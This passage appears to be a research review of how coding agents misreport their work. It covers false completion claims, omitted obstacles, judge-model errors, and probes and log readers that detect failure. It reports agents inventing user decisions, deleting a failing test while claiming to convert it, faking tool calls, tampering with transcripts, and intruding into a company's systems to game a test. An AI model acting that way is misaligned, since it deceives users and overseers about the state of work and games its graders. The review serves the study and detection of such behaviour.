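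This claim was false, but it is more like the unchecked assumptions behind many failed runs than a report that hides known evidence. The agent had changed the code and apparently believed the change would work. Many claims in the largest category are similar. In 71 of the 339 claims, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that its code didn't handle, which it might not have known. Misreported observations and misattributed evidence support this view most clearly, because in those cases the agent misdescribed something that had already happened. Those two categories cover at most 73 claims, or 22%.

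Requiring a challenge and an admission also selects for problems that users notice. A user will see that a server still crashes, but may never discover that a report gives the wrong number of changed files. To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and annotated one report from each. Of the 435 reports about work, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

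Correcting the admitted problems took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. A tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

A model can catch many of these claims when it is told what kinds to look for. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra extract each checkable claim from a report and compare it with the trajectory, using the four categories as a guide. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When GPT-6 Astra was told only to look for unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 60% and 79%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations could share errors with the detector, so these scores may be somewhat too high.

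Even so, the trajectories contained the evidence needed to reject most of the false claims, since FaithDetector used nothing that happened after the report. The agent that wrote the report may not have recognised that evidence.

### Why another study found severe cases in only 1.8% of sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation Transluce that also used SWE-chat. Transluce found that agents oversold their success in 34.7% of sessions. Its headline figure, 1.8%, counts only severe overselling. This restriction explains most of the difference from 37%.

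| Measure | What counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | A report with at least one claim that the record contradicts or doesn't establish | 37.2% of 435 reports |
| Transluce, any severity | A session with at least one claim that would mislead a reasonable user about the state of the work | 34.7% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce, severe | As above, and the behaviour is flagrant or has serious consequences | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |

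Transluce's instructions to its judge model, Claude Opus 5, include one example of severe overselling and one of milder overselling. In the milder one, the agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. This doesn't count as severe because the agent had reasonably inferred that the link worked, having written it into the code and the new version having gone live, and because the user could check the claim at a glance.

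In the severe example, the agent had to interview the user about a design. Its question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all sixteen questions. The agent invented a choice for each question, saved the choices in a file that other agents would treat as settled, and presented them to the user as the user's own decisions.

The severe category excludes cases where the agent seems to have believed its claim on some real basis, and the judge had to answer no whenever the evidence was unclear. Transluce designed the procedure mainly to avoid false alarms in this category. The 1.8% is therefore a cautious estimate of the worst cases a transcript can establish, not the rate of false reports.

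The rate doesn't measure deliberate deception either. A session can be severe because of its consequences alone, such as unreviewed code going live after a false claim that the tests had passed. An agent can also meet the standard for flagrancy by inventing a result, even if nothing shows what it believed. In the strongest cases, the agent's reasoning contradicts its report. Zhang quotes one in which the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user in its summary that the integration tests had been converted.

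The near match between 37.2% and 34.7% is partly luck. Transluce examined every message in a session, while Yang and colleagues examined one report per session. Transluce also counted misleading claims that the agent later corrected. Both choices raise Transluce's rate, but it also ignored claims too minor to mislead anyone, which lowers the rate. The rate also depends on which sessions are examined. When Transluce applied the same judge to its own staff's sessions, it found overselling in only 5.7% and severe overselling in 0.1%.

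### Errors by the judges

Most of these studies rely on language models to judge the reports, so some claims counted as false could be the judge's mistakes. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether the actions in a session supported the claims in its final report, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. Its decisions matched the human's only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.185). The judge accepted 67% of the claims, while the human accepted 36%.

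The judge therefore erred mostly in the agents' favour. For example, it wrongly accepted the claim "All tests pass" from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them. It rejected 35.3% of claims overall, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat this figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it.

The judge's task is easier in OverclaimBench. A program establishes which files the agent touched, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only decides how the agent's report describes them. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times, all eight agreed for 91% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed completeness or just failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4%. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, but the judge would have to be wrong very often to overturn the main result.

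### What a short report leaves out

A report must omit some details because it has to be much shorter than the work it describes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the work reports conveyed in SWE-chat sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. A model used to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

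These low figures are weak evidence of misreporting. A report should include the facts that the user needs, but it doesn't have to list every file the agent opened. Reports were also nearly as complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code as in other sessions (a difference of 1.6 percentage points).

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to measuring that. They wrote 4,799 questions about agents' runs on 37 software tasks, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A model given the full record answered 92.7% correctly, and one given only the agent's reports answered 52.0%. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, so they could retrieve most of the information missing from their reports.

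In one of these runs, an agent changing Django discovered that on some sites, a user who changed a password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports never mentioned this, so a developer who read only the reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

The gap was almost as large for important facts. Two models independently judged which of a sample of 200 questions mattered to someone supervising the work. On the questions both considered relevant, answers based on the full record were correct 91.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for answers based on the reports. Two human annotators attributed more than half of the missing information to reports that mentioned the right event with too little detail to be useful.

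Careless selection explains only part of the loss. When Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at the same length, accuracy rose by only about eight points. Most of the gap remained even though the model could choose again what to include, which suggests that much of the gap comes from compression.

Compression can explain why a report leaves out a risk or a failed attempt, and perhaps some of the gaps that reports in OverclaimBench don't mention, but not why a report falsely claims to be complete. "I read one of the 240 proofs" is only two words longer than "I read all 240 proofs", and the task asked the agent to describe its coverage.

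### Losing track of the work

The agent might instead have lost track of what it had read. Its context shows which files it opened, but no message lists the ones it didn't. To notice the gap, it has to compare a list of files with a long history of commands. An agent that requests a whole folder at once and gets back only part of the contents could sincerely report that it had read the folder.

An agent could also base its report on its plan instead of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further a session departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the actions (a correlation of 0.55). This would explain why an agent that planned to read every file might falsely claim to have done so.

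But part of that correlation follows from how they calculated it. They compared sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. If an agent carries out every step of its plan in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the actions, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the actions. It can do so only when the agent departs from the plan. The measure would therefore tend to rise with departures even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports.

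Two results count against the idea that agents overstate their work mainly because they lose track of it. Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed a complete review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it. If agents were just losing count, false claims of completeness should be much more common when only a few files are missing. The agents that Xu and colleagues questioned could also recall their own work very accurately, though those agents were doing different tasks.

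Some claims to have checked a file's contents may come from a subtler error, in which the agent reports what it expected to read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a defective step and asked it to sign off. Reports that approved the proof restated the bad step in its correct form, without noting any change, and said that the agent had checked the argument line by line. The model had the defective step in its context, but it may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected, possibly without noticing the difference.

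### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Anthropic and OpenAI now measure false reports of success and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding sessions. In the same card, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for deception in coding work and for situations where a search tool is broken.

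The problem persists in the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops an agent from doing its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file.

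OpenAI also found that additional instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. So the models can often report an obstacle when told to, and the omissions aren't simply due to an inability to notice it. The same model may therefore report more honestly in one scaffold than in another.

Companies' test results may be too favourable if models behave better when they detect a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with neutral, realistic prompts, and Transluce avoided it by using real sessions.

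### Training that rewards apparent success

The leading explanation for why agents would overclaim is that their training rewards it. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models often seek "apparent success", trying to look as if they have succeeded. Greenblatt cautioned that this impression came from unusual use, with agents working alone for long periods on very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and noted the view that overselling is less of a problem in Codex. OverclaimBench supports that view for explicit false claims but not for misleading reports as a whole, because the GPT models so often failed to mention gaps.

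In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader reads the final report but can't check whether the agent opened every file. An agent that reads 100 files and says so gets a high score. One that reads 40 but claims to have read 100 may get the same score for less work, while one that reads 40 and says so gets a lower score. Training would then favour the false claim over the honest one. The incentive is strongest on long or difficult tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

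Smyth and colleagues also suggest that an agent could learn to overstate its work without ever fooling a grader. If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does what it reports, it may learn to end every task with a claim of completion. It would never be trained to drop the claim when it had skipped some of the work.

Two observations fit the explanation. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that cheating was most common on its hardest tasks. Fabrications in failed Terminal-Bench runs usually began at or after lock-in, when real success had become unlikely. But a merely confused agent would also make more false claims on harder tasks, so these patterns don't establish the cause.

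The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learning to predict the output of an agent's tools began adding assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. The case shows that training can produce empty claims of success, though the model was imitating tools rather than reporting on its own work.

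Agents also sometimes tailor their actions to what they expect a grader to see. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a security test. METR investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. A grader that reads the transcript is therefore a better safeguard than one that reads only the agent's report, as long as the agent can't alter the transcript.

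OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. The correction may still have helped, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to having skipped part of a feasible one.

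Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same tasks, with graders that see only the final report for some copies and the full trajectory for others. They could then compare how often each copy overclaims.

Even a clear result would not show that agents intend to deceive. Training could make an agent habitually claim completion without considering whether the claim is true. That agent would write the same sentence as one that knowingly hides that it left files unread, so a reader couldn't tell them apart by comparing the sentence with the list of commands.

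## Whether agents hold signs of failure that they do not report

A false report of success reads the same whether the agent had no sign of failure or had one and left it out. Researchers have looked for such signs in the numbers a model computes as it writes, in the confidence it states after training that rewards accuracy, and in the log of its commands. Signs that the agent had but did not report would support the view that agents overclaim, but if there were none, the agent probably couldn't tell that it was failing.

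Agents can give more facts about a run than they include in their reports. Xu and colleagues questioned agents, each in an isolated copy of its own session, and the agents could answer most of the questions that their reports left open. Even at the end of 30 runs whose repairs passed hidden tests, a reader could answer only 57% of the questions from the reports, compared with 92% from the full record. But these questions were about recorded events, and an agent may be unable to predict whether its work will pass its tests, even with a perfect memory of the run.

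### Probes trained on internal states

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token the model processes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers.

Mammen and colleagues built a probe that predicts from a coding agent's hidden states whether its run succeeded. They take the final layer's hidden state at the end of each command the agent writes, just before the command runs. They leave out the last command, "submit", average the remaining states and compress the average to 64 numbers. A logistic regression uses these numbers to predict success, and Platt scaling adjusts its probabilities. The researchers also tried a method that measures how far and how steadily the hidden states move from step to step.

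Mammen and colleagues tested three open models of 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on 200 Bash tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 short Python problems, with at most ten turns each. They compared the probe with two methods that use only the probabilities the model gave to its own words. One averages these probabilities, and the other extracts 48 features of how they change during the run. They did not ask the models to state their confidence, so the results don't show whether the probe beats an agent's own estimate.

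These are averages over the nine pairings of model and task set. The last row is the score from using each pairing's average success rate as the estimate for every run.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on commands | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Movement of hidden states | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 48 features of word probabilities | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Average word probability | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
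| Average success rate | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 |

In every pairing, one of the two internal methods had the best AUROC and Brier score. The advantage comes from the probe on commands, since the movement method did no better on average than the 48 features. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor way to compare the methods, because always predicting the average success rate gives an ECE of 0.

### Why a probe may only recognise hard tasks

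Each model attempted each task once, so every comparison behind these AUROCs is between runs on different tasks. A probe could therefore score well by recognising hard tasks, without any information about how the attempt went. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) puts this in a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-task AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-task AUROC

Here λ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both runs attempt the same task. With one attempt per task, λ is zero, so the pooled score contains no information specific to the attempt.

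Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, describe two Django bugs that one agent attempted ten times each. It fixed the first bug nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the attempts and gives every attempt at the first bug a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90, but for either bug alone it is 0.5, because every attempt at the same bug gets the same score.

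A model's hidden states carry a lot of information about a task's difficulty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to read the hidden state after a model had seen a programming problem but before it had written anything. The probe predicted whether the model's first solution would pass with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. This was a prediction, made before there was any attempt to judge. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models to estimate their success before starting, the estimates reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.64. The gap is some evidence that models hold information they do not express, but the comparison is loose because their study used different models and much longer tasks.

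In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) looked for signs of failure while agents were still working. They ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, up to ten times on each of 1,231 software tasks, and tested the code after every edit. A probe of the model's hidden state at any point could predict whether the current code passed its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. For Laguna, it could also weakly predict whether the code would pass 25 steps later (AUROC of about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other).

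These scores also compare different tasks. The original code normally fails its tests, so a probe can also raise its score just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Silva and colleagues add that the agent may not use a property even if a probe can read it from the hidden states.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used runs from one of these benchmarks, in which each model had attempted 500 tasks ten times. They probed the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns, comparing successes and failures only within the same task. The average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one probe, at 0.551, did better than chance after correction for the number of tests. For Laguna, the data rule out an average above roughly 0.55, but not a faint signal. The hidden states did contain other information, since probes could identify the repository the agent was working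 on, in some cases perfectly.

This favours the view that agents can't tell they are failing, but only for the start of a run. The median run in this collection lasted 39 steps for Qwen3.6 and 55 for Laguna, so after ten turns many failing agents may not yet have made the mistake that caused the failure. The signal grows later in the run, and on complete runs a predictor that used only visible features, such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions, reached 0.656 within tasks. The researchers did not probe the hidden states at the end of a run, when the agent writes its report.

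Results from small models may not hold for strong ones either. In a comparison of 17 models on another benchmark, visible features predicted the weakest model's failures with a within-task AUROC of 0.83. For the two strongest models, the AUROCs were 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing.

Even a probe that works within tasks may be detecting something visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that pass text through the same layers several times, though not on agents. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, a probe on the hidden states ranked the right one higher about 74% of the time. A simple classifier based on the words in the visible text did so 75% of the time.

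### Confidence trained on outcomes

Another approach is to train the agent to state its confidence accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* does this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in text-based environments, mainly simulated household tasks. At every step, the agent writes an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its chance of eventually succeeding. In the live training, it attempts each task six times. Each stated confidence c then earns one minus its Brier score, where Y is 1 if that attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails:

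reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

The agent scores highest on average when it states its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, it averages 0.84 by saying 20% and 0.48 by saying 80%.

The study trained the agent with four variants of this reward. On household tasks, the agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and it still solved about a fifth of the tasks. But much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its mean confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs.

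Discrimination is harder to interpret because task difficulty and run length can again produce a good score. Failed runs last longer, so an early step is more likely than a late one to belong to a successful run. Scoring each step by its position alone gave an AUROC of 0.82 over whole runs, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's confidence and at most 0.80 for that of the trained versions. The study therefore compares steps in several ways.

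| Steps compared | Untrained | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any successful and failed runs, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Task averages only, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step number, whole run | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Training made the agent better at recognising early which tasks it would fail. Training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and no variant met the study's preset success criterion. However, only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

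The bottom row matters more for the dispute about overconfidence. With the effects of difficulty and run length removed, the untrained agent's confidence still ranked successful attempts above failed ones 63% of the time (95% interval, 57% to 72%). The confidence it reported when asked therefore carried a little information about whether an attempt succeeded. Some of that information may come from visible progress, such as having found the object that the task requires.

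In a text adventure game, training raised within-task AUROC over the first three steps by 0.07 on the tasks available for comparison. This is not good evidence of foresight, because the trained agent averaged only 0.51, which is chance level, and a version trained only to use the right answer format scored 0.52.

More accurate confidence after training also doesn't show that the agent already had the information, because rewards based on outcomes can teach it new facts, such as which kinds of household task it usually fails.

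### What outside readers find in the log

If an outside reader can spot a failure in the log, the evidence was in the agent's context too. To measure how well readers do this, Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 runs from their failure map into a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They asked six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run.

The best judge picked the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of faulty software runs and 32.3% of faulty terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time. Some misses may be due to the labels, because human annotators also disagree about where the first mistake occurs.

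The highest F1 score for judging whether a terminal run contained any mistake at all was 88%. A judge that flagged every run would have scored 86%, because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. The judges also differed a good deal in strictness. By the published figures, GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the faulty terminal runs but also flagged about 80% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, catching 92% of the faulty runs and flagging about half of the correct ones. On software runs, Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the faulty ones.

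Readers judge a run better when they can compare it with another attempt at the same task. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash read pairs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs and score each run from 1 to 20. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, because using only the most likely score produced many ties. When they combined three criteria, the successful run scored higher 78.3% of the time. In one pair, both agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other agent built a new database and never checked its query against the real one, an omission the model detected.

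Task difficulty can't explain this result. But the runs came from several scaffolds, so the reader may sometimes have recognised the better scaffold instead of the better attempt.

### Choosing among several runs

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small reader, Scout, with 4 billion parameters. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the human labels for each run and had it explain why each step was right or wrong. They first trained Scout to imitate these explanations for 1,904 runs, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write its own.

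The reward had to account for the fact that most steps are correct. If it averaged Scout's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones, calling every step correct would earn 0.5. For faulty runs, the researchers therefore multiplied the two accuracies, so the product is zero if Scout calls every step correct. They also added a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole run. On held-out runs, Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger frontier models.

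They then used Scout to choose among five finished runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, taking the runs from those Kwok and colleagues had used. Scout read each log separately and estimated the probability that the run was correct, and they selected the run with the highest probability. A single run by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 81.8% of the time, while Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, a gain of seven or eight tasks. Choosing from the same runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% and Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.9%, slightly worse than relying on one run.

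Most of Scout's training runs also came from Terminal-Bench, so it may have learned what correct solutions to some of these tasks look like. The gains were smaller elsewhere, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the biology tasks in BixBench, a field that Scout's training had left out.

Most of the computing goes into having the agent do the whole job five times. Scout probably adds little, since it is a small model and reads each log once. Comparing runs in pairs takes more reading, because five runs make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. Kwok and colleagues' tournament method compares every run with a few leading candidates, which would cut the 190 comparisons to 74 with three leaders. Each run also needs its own copy of the machine, so repeated runs don't suit work such as sending emails or changing a live database. If all five runs fail, the user still gets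 a failed one.

Reading a run while it is in progress is much less useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early would increase the number of tasks solved on a fixed budget only if the monitor had a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

Scout's results show that finished logs contain signs of failure, as FaithDetector's did for false claims, but not that the agent recognised those signs. Scout needed human labels on almost two thousand runs to learn to use them, and far larger models without that training chose less well. This fits better with the view that agents lack the skill to recognise failure from the evidence they have than with the view that they recognise it but don't report it.

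### An experiment that would decide

No existing study compares an agent's stated confidence, a probe of its hidden states and an outside reader's judgment on the same finished runs. To do so, researchers could have one model attempt several hundred terminal tasks ten times each and keep the tasks with both successes and failures. After the agent writes its closing message, but before anyone runs the tests, they would ask a copy of the session how likely it is that the run succeeded. They would also apply the probe to the hidden states and give the log to the outside reader, both trained on other tasks. They would compare each run only with other runs of the same task.

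| Result within tasks | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| All three are near chance | The run left no readable sign of failure, so the agent couldn't tell |
| Only the outside reader does well | The evidence was in the log, but the agent did not recognise it |
| The probe does well and stated confidence does not | The model may register failures that it doesn't express |
| Stated confidence does well, but closing messages still claim success on failed runs | The agent can tell when asked and overclaims in its report |

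The third result would need a follow-up, because hidden states also encode the text the model has just read, including any error messages. If the probe did no better than the outside reader, it might only be detecting those messages. Researchers could then shift the hidden states in the direction the probe associates with failure and check whether the agent's stated confidence falls. Silva and colleagues propose a similar test for an agent's edits.

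The experiment does not need a huge number of tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 usable tasks for Laguna, enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55. Probes require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers could run the full version only on open models. For Claude or GPT models, they could still compare the closing message with the stated probability and the outside reader, which is enough to detect the last result in the table.
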